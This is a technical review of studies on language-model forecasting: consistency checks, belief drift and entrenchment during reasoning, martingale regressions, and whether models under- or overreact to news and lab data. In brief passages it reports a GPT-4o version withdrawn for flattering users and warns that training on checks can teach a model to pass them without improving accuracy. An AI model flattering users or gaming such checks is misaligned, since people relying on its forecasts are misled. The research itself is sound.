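| Repair | Failures on the repaired check | Average violation, all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% before, 9% after | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% before, 3% after | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 27% before, 20% after | 0.017 | 0.173 |

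Repairing negation made the model worse overall. Its failures on the "and" check, for example, rose from 20% to 65%. Paleka and colleagues concluded that repairing one check doesn't reliably improve the others or the accuracy of the forecasts. The expected-evidence repair, however, lowered the average violation by more than 40% and slightly improved the Brier score. But this was a small experiment with one weak model, and they didn't regard it as clear evidence.

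The formula does not account for which answer is more accurate. If a model gives an event 10% and its opposite 60%, the negation repair raises the first answer to about 21%. This improves the forecast if the model underestimated the event but worsens it if the model only misread the reversed question. Potash found that models differ in which answer is less accurate. Where Gemini's answers conflicted most, its direct answer was usually further from the truth than the one implied by its other estimates. For Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer was more accurate on average.

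The repair can also leave forecasts inconsistent on the check it targets. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system repairs the first answer using the second, which gives about 55%, and the second using the third, which gives about 65%, so the first two answers are still ten points apart. More rounds narrow such gaps but quickly become expensive. Using all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and Paleka and colleagues estimated that four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question.

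A repair based on judgment has worked better. FutureSearch, which builds forecasting agents, reports in *The best forecasters agree with themselves* that current agents rarely fail plain logical checks, so it looks for forecasts that are logically possible but make no sense together. For example, an agent might give an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. Together, these imply about an 88% chance that Russia would invade Austria if it invaded any such country. A reviewing model finds conflicts like this and decides which forecast to change, in this case mostly the one about Austria.

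FutureSearch tested the method on nine agents and 1,430 questions. Agents whose forecasts needed less repair tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The repairs improved all nine agents' Brier scores by 0.0003 to 0.0031, but only four of the improvements were statistically significant. The reviewing model uses its own knowledge to choose the repairs, so some of the improvement may come from that knowledge rather than from making the forecasts consistent.

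### Training for consistency

Training a model on outcomes can make it more consistent even without rewarding consistency directly. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 50,000 questions drawn from news articles, rewarding correct answers and well-judged probabilities. When they applied the ten checks after training, the model's average violation of the expected-evidence check had fallen from 0.041 to 0.034, but its violations of the negation check had increased.

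*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a newer method that trains a model on ForecastBench questions. The training improved the model's Brier score and every kind of consistency measured. These improvements held in three training runs, on test questions released between May and July 2026.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes penalizing a model during training by the profit a bettor could guarantee against it. A developer could apply this penalty to questions about the distant future, because it doesn't depend on any outcome. Andrews stresses that the penalty can only supplement other training, since a model's beliefs can be consistent but badly wrong. Training directly on a set of checks could also teach a model to pass them without becoming more accurate.

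### Hypothetical answers and real revisions

These checks all compare answers that a model gives at one moment, before it receives any evidence. Suppose the model in the rate-cut example corrects its first answer to 40%. It now passes, because its conditional answers of 60% and 20% average to 40%. But if it actually moves to 75% whenever unemployment rises and to 20% whenever it doesn't, its posteriors average 47.5%, an upward drift of 7.5 points. A model can also fail the check because it answers hypothetical questions carelessly, yet respond sensibly when the news arrives.

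A single move to 75% wouldn't prove that the model's forecasts were inconsistent, because a real report contains details that the hypothetical question left out. For example, unemployment might have risen by much more than expected. Over many such reports, though, the large and small rises should balance, and the model's forecasts should average the 60% it gave in advance.

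## Drift when a model gets no new evidence

A model can change its forecast without new evidence, just by reasoning for longer. Such a change isn't a fault in itself, but over many similar questions it shouldn't be predictable from the model's initial belief. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado et al., 2025) tested six language models for predictable changes of this kind. In most of the experiments, beliefs moved further in the direction they already leaned, a pattern the paper calls *belief entrenchment*.

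### The regression and the experiments

The test is a regression of updates on priors:

update = β₀ + β₁ × prior + noise

The coefficient β₁ is the slope on the prior. He and colleagues call it the Martingale Score, and it should be zero. They also considered predicting only whether each belief would rise or fall, but this ignores the sizes of the updates and gave erratic results.

They used three kinds of question:

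- **Forecasting:** questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket about events after the models' training data ended.
- **r/ChangeMyView:** statements from a Reddit forum where people post a view they hold and invite others to argue against it.
- **Paper decisions:** whether ICLR, a machine-learning conference, should accept a paper. The model got the abstract and the reviews at the start.

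The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Each ran under three conditions: no standing instructions, a "critical thinking" prompt to consider that it might be wrong, and a "prior-conforming" prompt to argue only for its existing belief. In the chain-of-thought runs, the model reasoned alone in separate steps. In the debate runs, two copies of the model argued for opposite positions. GPT-4o, as the belief reader, then gave a probability for every step. Each combination of settings covered more than 100 questions.

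The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought settings and statistically significant in 48 of those. The table shows the average slope per reasoning step across the six models.

| Questions | Chain of thought, no prompt | Chain of thought, critical thinking | Chain of thought, prior-conforming | Debate, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
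| Paper decisions | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

He et al. report overall chain-of-thought averages of 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper decisions. The paper-decision figure matches the average of the absolute values, while the signed average is 0.057.

The prior-conforming prompt is a useful check on the test because it tells the model to be one-sided. It doubled the slope on forecasting questions, as expected, but made little difference on r/ChangeMyView. On paper decisions, it produced negative slopes for three of the six models, the only negative chain-of-thought slopes in the study. This may be because a one-sided argument convinces the reader in its first step, leaving little room for the belief to move further. A low slope therefore doesn't show that the reasoning was balanced.

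The results for debate depend heavily on the kind of question. On forecasting questions, none of the 18 slopes was significant. The individual estimates were noisy (a debate slope of −0.093 wasn't significant, while a chain-of-thought slope of 0.012 was), but their average was close to zero, so debate may have removed the entrenchment. On paper decisions, 11 of the 18 slopes were significant, and the average was higher than for chain of thought. He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment overall, but it evidently didn't on paper decisions. These beliefs also come from a reader of the transcript, so they don't show how a separate judge would respond to the debate.

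He et al. also tested the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 because it was too eager to please users. Its chain-of-thought slopes were 0.016 on forecasting and 0.070 on r/ChangeMyView, compared with 0.002 and 0.067 for a version from a week later. The prompts differed somewhat between the two tests, but the slope seems to be a poor indicator of whether a model flatters people.

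### What a slope of 0.04 does to a belief

The slope alone doesn't determine how far a belief moves, because the regression also has an intercept, β₀. Suppose the line crosses zero at 50%, so a belief of 50% doesn't move on average. With a slope of 0.04, a belief of 80% then rises on average by 0.04 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points, in one step, and a belief of 20% falls by the same amount.

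If the slope stays the same, the belief's distance from 50% grows by 4% at every step. The change in any one step is too small to notice, but a belief that starts at 80% reaches 88% after six steps and 94% after ten. The growth can't continue at this rate, since the belief would pass 100% at the fourteenth step.

If the line crosses zero somewhere else, each belief moves by a different amount, but the gap between two beliefs still grows at the same rate. With an intercept of zero, for instance, a belief of 80% rises by 3.2 points in a step and a belief of 20% rises by 0.8. Every belief then drifts upward, and the slope measures only how much faster the high ones rise.

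### What the belief reader measures

GPT-4o, not the models that did the reasoning, produced the numbers in these regressions. He et al. chose this method because models' own confidence figures are often unreliable, and because users also have to go by what a model writes. But their prompt asks GPT-4o for its own probability, as an independent observer, after each step. The result may therefore reflect how far the text has persuaded GPT-4o more than how confident the reasoning model sounds. If GPT-4o treats each restatement of an argument as new support, its probability will rise even when the reasoning model's confidence stays the same.

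GPT-4o also saw the whole text and filled in the beliefs for all the steps at once. The prompt told it to consider only the current and earlier steps, but the ending may still have influenced its early numbers. He et al. don't report a test of this, though simple arithmetic suggests it could matter.

Suppose a true first belief is either 30% or 70%, and then rises or falls by 20 points with equal probability, so the true slope is zero. Suppose also that knowing the ending pulls the reader's estimate of each first belief a tenth of the way toward the final one. A text that goes from 70% to 90% then gets a first reading of 72%, and one that goes from 70% to 50% gets 68%. For each starting belief, the higher reading comes before the rise, so the slope for this update is 0.09 even though no belief moved predictably.

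He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's numbers with those of other readers. The correlations were between 0.75 and 0.78 for three other models, and 0.88 and 0.72 for two people who each read about 20 problems. The researchers conclude that bias in the reader is very unlikely to explain their results. But a high correlation shows only that the readers agree about which texts and steps deserve higher numbers, and readers who share a bias would also agree. Recalculating the slopes with each reader's numbers would be more informative. Random error is a less plausible explanation because independent noise in the readings lowers the slope.

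### Hedged first statements

A positive slope can also appear when the model never changes its mind. Writers often begin cautiously and state their view more firmly at the end, and a model trained on human writing may do the same. He and colleagues don't separate this habit from entrenchment, but its effect on their measure is easy to calculate.

Suppose a model's belief stays at 80% on one question and 20% on another, but its opening text understates each belief's distance from 50% by a tenth. A reader estimating the beliefs from that text gives 77% and 23%. By the end, the reader's estimates match the real beliefs, so one has risen three points and the other has fallen three. The first estimates were 54 points apart, so the slope of the change against the first estimate is 6/54, or 0.11.

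That is the slope from the first reading to the last, whereas the published slopes are per step. The largest comparison between readers had about 6.5 beliefs per problem, or five to six updates. At a slope of 0.037 per step, the distance from 50% grows by 20% to 24% over those updates. Hedging could explain all of this growth if the opening text shrank the distance by 17% to 20%, which is plausible. At the r/ChangeMyView average of 0.103, the opening would have to shrink it by about 40%, so hedging alone is a less convincing explanation there.

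The two explanations call for different fixes. If the model is entrenching itself, its final stated belief is suspect, and a user might do better with the first one. If it is hedging at the start, the final statement reflects what the model actually believes, and the first one needs correcting.

### The link with accuracy

Accuracy might help decide between the two explanations. He et al. compared the slope with the Brier score across setups, each a combination of model, prompt, way of reasoning and kind of question. Setups with slopes further from zero tended to have worse scores. For chain of thought on forecasting questions, a slope of zero went with a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, which is what a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. A slope of 0.04 went with a score worse than 0.25. The link remained when they controlled for all four components of the setup.

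The evidence linking entrenchment to lower accuracy is a correlation across setups, although He and colleagues describe it as showing that entrenchment causes the loss of accuracy. The prior-conforming prompt, for example, might raise the slope and independently make the reasoning worse. A better experiment, which they suggest for future work, would train a model to have a smaller slope and then test whether its forecasts improved. They also say that they did not establish the link for paper decisions, possibly because the conference's own decisions are a noisy standard.

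Ignoring the slope's sign makes the link harder to interpret, because slopes of −0.09 and +0.09 count as equal failures even though only the positive one indicates entrenchment. In debates on forecasting questions, the true slopes may all be close to zero, so the absolute value may mostly measure noise.

The link may also depend on how good the forecasters are. Suppose reasoning moves a model from 60% to 70% on a group of events. The expected Brier score worsens from 0.26 to 0.29 if half of the events happen, but improves from 0.21 to 0.19 if three-quarters do. The models in this study scored close to 0.25, so they had little basis for moving away from 50%. The same drift could improve the forecasts of a stronger but underconfident model.

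Poor final scores don't rule out hedging either. They suggest that the final beliefs were too extreme, but the model may have held those beliefs from the start and first stated them cautiously. He and colleagues found that updates moved toward the truth slightly more often than away from it, so the reasoning wasn't only reinforcing errors. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained extensively to reason before answering, was the least prone to entrench, and its updates were the most likely to move toward the truth.

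### Newer models

One way to avoid the hedging problem is to make the model answer before it writes any reasoning. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, did this with Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained for forecasting. They inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model had to answer immediately, then compared these answers with the ones it gave after normal reasoning. The questions had short answers, such as a name, and the prompt contained the same information both times.

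The model's stated confidence drifted little when it reasoned before answering. Its confidence with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test questions, with no systematic shift up or down. On 67% of the questions, its immediate answer was also the one it gave most often after reasoning.

Reasoning raised the probability the model computed for its leading answer on 67% of the questions. When its immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning only 4% of the time and ended on the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

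A rational belief can rise on two-thirds of the questions if it falls much further on the rest, so the 67% figure alone doesn't prove drift. But reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points, so it seems to have made the model more committed much more often than it made the model right.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracked a similar quantity in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images as well as text, as it worked on mathematics problems. The probability of the answer it eventually gave rose as it worked. Some rise is inevitable, because the researchers chose which answer to track after seeing the model's final answer. The more informative result is that the probability rose at about the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong.

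Drift may occur because the model commits to an answer early and then writes text that fits it. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) models this process. The model picks a hypothesis at the start, which makes each later token more likely to support that hypothesis. If confidence depends on how consistent the text is, it rises with length, but the chance of being right stays the same because the model chose the hypothesis before it began to reason. The proof assumes that the model never abandons its first hypothesis, which is too strong for models that sometimes correct themselves.

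*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found some signs of early commitment in Mistral-7B, a small older model. When the model already strongly favored one answer, it wrote less, focused on explaining that answer and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the others. Early commitment could produce this pattern, but a reasoner with good grounds for confidence would also have less to explain.

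A model's final answer can also differ from the beliefs it states in its reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied whether models' own values bias their estimates of quantities. It used GPT-5.5 to list every estimate in a model's reasoning. For some models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the final answer was often more biased than the last estimate in the reasoning. A test that stopped at the end of the reasoning would miss this change.

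None of these studies repeats the regression by He and colleagues. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran it on five frontier models and found negative slopes, but those models received new experimental data in every round. The case for entrenchment without new evidence therefore still depends mainly on results from 2024 and 2025 models.

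### A belief that cannot drift

The result of a drift test also depends on what counts as the model's belief partway through its reasoning. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) stop a model at some point, let it finish its reasoning many times from there, and treat how often it reaches each answer as its belief at that point. They used this method on 16 models and found, for example, cases where the right answer was the most frequent early on but not later.

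Under this definition, however, every model passes a drift test. Suppose a model that is halfway through writing would go on to answer "yes" 70% of the time. After one more paragraph, that figure might be 90% or 50%, depending on the paragraph. But the average over all the paragraphs the model might write, weighted by how often it writes each one, must be 70%, because these are the same final answers sorted into groups. This follows from the law of total expectation and holds for any model, no matter how biased.

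A model whose reasoning always leads it to adopt its first idea would therefore pass, since its final answer was predictable from the start. This kind of belief predicts what the model will say rather than measuring how strongly the text so far supports the answer. Stated probabilities and belief readers can reveal drift because an early number need not match the average later one.

### Predictions from a model's own samples

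Drift becomes possible again if the model predicts a series of separate events and treats its own guesses as data. Suppose a model sees a list of coin tosses and gives the probability that the next toss is heads. A researcher uses that probability to draw a random result, adds it to the list as if it were real, and asks for the next prediction.

A Bayesian that invents coin tosses by sampling from its own predictions may change its prediction after each one, but the changes should average to zero. Suppose it starts out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely and sees two heads in three real tosses. Its probability of heads on the next toss is 60%. If it invents a head, its next prediction is 66.7%, and if it invents a tail, 50%. The average is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60. A model that also starts at 60% but goes to 75% after heads and 50% after tails averages 65%, so on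 average its invented tosses make it more confident in heads, even though they contain no new evidence.

When a forecaster's beliefs drift in response to real news, it may have applied Bayes' rule correctly but had the wrong probabilities for the evidence. This design rules out that explanation because the model's own probabilities generate the evidence, so it arrives exactly as often as the model predicts.

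Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran this kind of test. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. They state the requirement as

P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

where Z₁ to Zₙ are the real observations and k is any number of steps ahead. Before anyone sees the next toss, the model should give heads the same chance on that toss as on one many tosses later. This holds only for data whose order doesn't matter, such as tosses of one coin. Tomorrow's weather and next month's can rightly have different forecasts.

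Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial. It asks a language model to invent the remaining results, repeats this many times and uses the average to decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model's predictions drift as it adds patients, the decision depends partly on information the model made up. The researchers call this an *introspective hallucination*.

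They tested several models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, on artificial data with known properties, and compared each with a Bayesian reasoner:

- **Coin tosses:** after 50 real tosses, most models stayed within the Bayesian range when they added 25 of their own. The main exception was GPT-4. When they added 100, failures were more frequent.
- **Numbers from a bell curve:** after 100 real numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed over the next 50. GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian reference in other versions of the task.
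- **Symptoms and diseases described in words:** after 80 patients, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 departed from the Bayesian reference over the next 40.

The failures on long runs may come from occasional errors rather than a steady drift in one direction. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 22% chance of going wrong at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues make this point, so they concentrated on shorter runs and removed outliers. They still conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

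In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025), Chlon, Khamis and colleagues argue against treating this kind of failure as simple proof that a model isn't Bayesian. They study a related violation, in which a model's predictions change when the same examples appear in a different order. They measure its effect by how much more *log loss* the model has than a Bayesian would, where log loss is a penalty for giving low probability to what actually happens. In their tests, the models' predictions were closer to a Bayesian's than to the raw frequencies in the examples, especially when there were few examples. A model can therefore break the rule while losing little accuracy. For the drug company, the size of the drift matters more than whether the model is strictly Bayesian.

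### Answering the same question repeatedly

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions instead of invented coin tosses, which people rarely ask chatbots for. The researchers told a model to answer one question repeatedly in a single sequence, writing one letter per line. Before each line, they computed the exact probability of every option from the model's output. The model's earlier answers contain no outside information, so these probabilities shouldn't drift.

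With Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities shifted markedly over about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the accumulating answers give the model information about its own uncertainty. It keeps giving the same answer if they all agree and keeps varying its answers if they differ. They note that a steady average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

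Two methods reduced the early drift. The first is to ask the question several times in separate conversations and put those *seed answers* in the prompt before the sequence begins. Five seed answers removed most of the drift. The second is to fine-tune the model so that its prediction for an early answer matches its average prediction for a later one. If training makes this mismatch small enough, the remaining drift is provably small too, provided that the model is flexible enough to learn the behavior and the researchers draw enough samples. In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, fine-tuning reduced the drift more than seed answers did, and combining the two reduced it most.

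The table shows how the methods affected Llama-3.1-8B's answers on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right. The Brier score here adds up the errors across all the answer options, so it isn't comparable with scores for yes-or-no questions.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
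| Ask once | 78% | 0.107 | 0.345 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50% | 0.127 | 0.643 |
| Repeated answers, one seed | 74% | 0.152 | 0.384 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78% | 0.197 | 0.432 |
| Fine-tuned, one seed | 78% | 0.114 | 0.354 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77% | 0.067 | 0.330 |

Without seeds, the model's belief settled, but its repeated answers were much less accurate than a single direct answer. Part of the drift may come from the unusual task, since a model writing a long list of letters may vary them only because such lists usually vary. Seed answers would help with that by showing what the model's normal answers look like.

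Using five seeds restored the accuracy but left the calibration error almost twice as high as when the model answered once. On a general knowledge test, the same method roughly halved the calibration error. Kim and colleagues accept that removing drift doesn't guarantee calibration. Their fine-tuning pulls early predictions toward later ones whether or not the later ones are correct.

Both of their models are small, but a larger model would not necessarily be more stable. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its context grows. It used multiple-choice questions on which any option counts as correct, so a model can't fail for lack of knowledge. Size alone didn't improve consistency. Further training on code and mathematics did, although the models trained this way also made more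 logical errors.

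## Whether models move too little or too much on new evidence

A belief should move when relevant evidence arrives, so a test has to measure whether it moves by the right amount. Researchers who gave models news mostly concluded that the models moved too little, while those who gave them experimental results or columns of numbers mostly found that they moved too much.

### Small models compared with a human crowd

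Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared six small open models with the human forecasters on Metaculus. Their test, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs, each made up of a yes-or-no question and a news item. They found the news by taking a comment on a question, searching for articles from the week before it, and keeping the headline that best matched the comment.

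Each model forecast the question twice, first as of the day it opened and then as of the date of the news, with the headline in the prompt. It answered on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 10 (almost certain). Yuan and colleagues compared the change in its answer with the change in the crowd's forecast over the same period. They didn't use the outcome, because it can't show how far one piece of news should have moved a forecast. A forecaster who gives 5% to an event that then happens may still have judged the evidence correctly.

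In the table, the directions match if the model's forecast and the crowd's forecast both rose, both fell or both stayed the same. Each model marked R1 had extra training in reasoning and is followed by the ordinary model from the same family.

| Model | Direction matched, stated confidence | Direction matched, computed probabilities | Mean squared error of the shift | Change in squared distance from the crowd |
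|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen 1.5B | 25% | 25% | 0.0258 | +0.0232 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 24% | 23% | 0.0262 | +0.0238 |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 35% | 34% | 0.0232 | +0.0210 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26% | 25% | 0.0256 | +0.0231 |
| R1 Llama 8B | 34% | 33% | 0.0237 | +0.0214 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 21% | 0.0267 | +0.0244 |

The last two columns use stated confidence. Every model ended up further from the crowd after reading the news than before.

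Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often get the direction right but move much too little. Their table doesn't support the claim about direction, since random guessing among up, down and unchanged would match the crowd a third of the time. A separate experiment supports that claim better. When they asked the models directly whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, the two larger R1 models matched the crowd 47% and 49% of the time.

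The evidence that the shifts were too small is also weaker than it seems, because squared error penalizes a shift ten points too small as much as one ten points too large. A model could also move only in steps of about ten points, while any change in the crowd's forecast counted as movement. If the crowd went from 60% to 61% and the model sensibly kept its answer, the test recorded a mismatch. Yuan and colleagues also rescaled the crowd's probability for the correct answer, so that 50% stayed at 50% but 90% became 70%. A model that exactly copied a rise from 50% to 90% would therefore seem to have moved twice as far as the crowd.

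When the prompt contained every news item so far instead of only the latest, the match rate fell from 35% to 32% for R1 Qwen 7B and from 34% to 30% for R1 Llama 8B. Adding the crowd's forecast to the prompt made no measurable difference. All six models are much weaker than the forecasting systems of 2026, so these results may not apply to newer models.

### Why trailing a crowd can be rational

Suppose a report moves the crowd from 60% to 80%, but a model sees only a vague headline that justifies 65%. If the model moves to 65%, it is 15 points below the crowd but still satisfies the martingale property, because its next revision can't be predicted from what it has read. A model that matched the crowd could violate the property, since the average of many human forecasts often adjusts slowly to new evidence.

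Ye and colleagues separate two reasons why a forecast may fall short. The *information gap* is the difference between the probability supported by all the available evidence and the probability supported by the evidence the model has found. The *reporting gap* is the difference between the probability supported by the model's evidence and the probability it gives. Only the reporting gap is a fault in updating, but comparing the model's forecast with a crowd's does not separate the two gaps.

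A researcher can test whether a model underreacts or overreacts by regressing each revision of a forecast on the previous revision, as Nordhaus did with economic forecasts. A positive slope means that the model moved too little, and a negative slope means that it moved too much. The test needs at least three forecasts per question. EvolveCast has several news items for some questions, so its data would allow the test, but only in the version where the prompt keeps all the earlier news. In the main version, a forecast might move back toward its earlier value simply because the prompt no longer includes an earlier headline.

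A researcher could also check whether the model tends to revise its forecasts toward the crowd's earlier forecast. This tendency would indicate a fault only if the model had seen the crowd's forecast.

*Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) extends revision tests to forecasts that give a probability distribution for a quantity, such as next year's inflation. Suppose a researcher divides the range of possible values into ten bands that are equally likely under the old forecast. A new forecast will usually favor some bands over others, but over many revisions each band should receive 10% of the new probability on average. If the top band averages 15%, the forecasts drift upward, and the researcher can detect this without a crowd forecast or a known outcome.

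### Agents that follow the news for months

Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, tested much stronger models. They replayed the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time and let each agent decide which of 330 questions to revise. Some of the questions had markets on Polymarket, and on several of these GPT 5.5's forecasts moved with the market price. Its forecasts for the next prime minister of Nepal trailed the market slightly, which Goel and colleagues attribute to missing information, because the news archive lacked social media posts. Its Super Bowl forecasts moved before the market did.

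Another of their experiments gives better evidence of underreaction. They started every agent with the same poor forecasts, taken from the weakest agent. Most agents improved on these, but none reached the score for making no forecasts. Some had scored above that level when they started with their own forecasts. As questions resolved, the agents could see that the forecasts they had been given were scoring badly, so a rational agent would have distrusted and replaced them.

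GPT 5.5's top answer was right on 24.8% of the questions when it followed the news day by day, and on 31.2% when it received each question afresh one day before the answer came out. Some of this difference probably arose because the agent following the news had hundreds of questions to keep up with, while the fresh test presented one at a time. If an agent never returns to a question, its forecast becomes outdated even if the agent responds properly to the evidence it reads.

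In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT's forecasts of American inflation in real time and found them similarly stale and largely inaccurate. When they instead prompted a model to predict from a date in the past, its forecasts were about as good as those from standard methods, but the model may have already seen the outcomes in its training data.

Agents in FutureSim could also overreact. When a search returned weak or old evidence, agents that kept notes often stayed with a sensible earlier forecast, while agents without notes reasoned from scratch and sometimes switched to a plausible answer that the evidence didn't support.

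### Models that choose experiments

Akke and colleagues found overreaction when they asked five frontier models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) to find the best combination of ingredients or conditions, giving them new laboratory data each round. One of the seven datasets covered a chemical reaction with 1,728 versions that differed in base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature. The model chose five versions, saw their results, and then chose five more, for ten rounds. The other datasets covered proteins, peptides, solar-cell materials, metal catalysts and a second reaction.

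The researchers varied how much the models could use their prior knowledge. In one condition, the prompt gave the real names and properties of the chemicals. In another, it kept most of the properties but replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1." In the third, it removed the chemistry and described the choices as cars, animals and trees.

The study measured the model's beliefs in two ways. In the first, GPT-5-mini read the model's reasoning and estimated the probability that each option belonged to the best combination. The second inferred beliefs from how often each option appeared among the experiments the model chose. The two measures had a correlation of 0.76. This analysis excluded the catalyst dataset because beliefs about its mixtures were too hard to determine.

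In every round and all three conditions, excess movement was positive and the slope on the prior was negative, both signs of overreaction. Beliefs moved about three times as much on the first update as on later ones. The tests indicate that this first update was larger than the data justified, even though a large update is natural when the model first receives real data. The overreaction also appeared when the prompt contained no chemistry, so it doesn't depend on knowledge of the subject.

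The experiments a model chooses are an uncertain guide to its beliefs. A scientist might try one solvent this week and another the next to learn about both, and a belief inferred from those choices would swing back and forth even though the scientist hadn't changed their mind. The beliefs that GPT-5-mini read from the model's reasoning don't have this problem, and they showed the same overreaction. GPT-5-mini could see which experiments the model chose, but it doesn't seem to have just copied those choices, since in 35% of the batches the model chose none of the options to which GPT-5-mini had given the highest probability.

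### How reading errors imitate overreaction

Errors in measuring a model's beliefs can make it appear to overreact even if it is rational. Suppose its belief stays at 70% and the second measurement is correct. If the first measurement is 75%, the belief appears to have fallen, and if it is 65%, the belief appears to have risen. High first measurements tend to precede falls and low ones rises, so regressing the change in belief on the prior gives a negative slope even though the belief never changed.

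To calculate the size of this effect, let β be the true prior, β′ the true posterior, and ε and ε′ the errors in reading them. The errors average zero, have variance σ² and are independent of each other and of the beliefs. The recorded prior and update are

recorded prior = β + ε

recorded update = (β′ − β) + ε′ − ε

The error ε enters the prior with a plus sign and the update with a minus sign. This lowers the covariance between them by σ². It also raises the variance of the recorded prior from Var(β) to Var(β) + σ². The slope is the covariance divided by the variance. For a rational model, the true covariance is zero, so the recorded slope is

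−σ² / (Var(β) + σ²)

If the true priors have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the reading errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, this is −0.0025 / (0.04 + 0.0025), or about −0.059. A researcher could easily mistake that for mild overreaction.

Errors inflate movement as well. Two readings of an unchanged belief differ by ε′ − ε, and the square of this difference averages 2σ². Errors also lower measured uncertainty, but by the same average amount at every reading, so they don't change how much it falls on average. Excess movement therefore rises by an average of 2σ² per step. With the same numbers, that adds 0.005 per step and 0.05 over ten steps, a fifth of the total movement expected of a rational forecaster on a question that starts at 50% and resolves.

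Augenblick and Rabin had already worked out how noise affects movement, but used this only to judge whether noise could explain their results. Akke and colleagues correct for the effect. Claude Opus 4.8 found the bias while checking their work for bugs, but its proposed fix did not fully remove the bias.

Their remedy for the slope uses the reading from one round earlier:

corrected slope = Cov(update, earlier reading) / Cov(prior, earlier reading)

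The error in the earlier reading doesn't appear in the prior or the update, so on average it doesn't change the earlier reading's covariance with either. If the model is rational, its earlier belief also can't predict the update, so the corrected slope is zero.

For movement, they estimate the noise from the data. An error in one reading pushes the change before it and the change after it in opposite directions, so the product of two consecutive changes averages −σ². They multiply that product by −2 to estimate the extra movement, then subtract it. Real overreaction also makes consecutive changes reverse, so this method tends to subtract some of it along with the noise. The overreaction they found is therefore more likely to be an underestimate.

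They checked both corrections on a simulated rational agent in 300 artificial campaigns, with about as much noise as they had estimated in the models' beliefs.

| Test | Uncorrected | Predicted effect of noise | Corrected | 95% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope on the prior | −0.035 | −0.040 | +0.002 | −0.003 to +0.007 |
| Excess movement | +0.024 | +0.025 | −0.001 | −0.004 to +0.002 |

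Without the corrections, both tests would have wrongly shown that the rational agent overreacted. The corrections also worked when most of the agent's beliefs were close to 0% or 100%. But the slope correction needs an earlier reading, and a campaign's first update has none, so the correction can't be used there.

Independent errors lower the slope, so the positive slopes that He and colleagues found when models reasoned without new evidence may understate the entrenchment. If the beliefs in that study had a spread of 0.20 and the errors had a spread of 0.05, a recorded slope of 0.037 would mean a true slope of about 0.10. In debates about forecasting questions, they found slopes near −0.01, which errors of just two percentage points would produce even if the true slope were zero.

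The corrections fail if the errors aren't independent, which could happen if a reader misjudges a model's tone in a similar way from one round to the next. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the next one and 0.25 with the one after that, and the spreads are the same as before, a rational model would have a corrected slope of −0.015.

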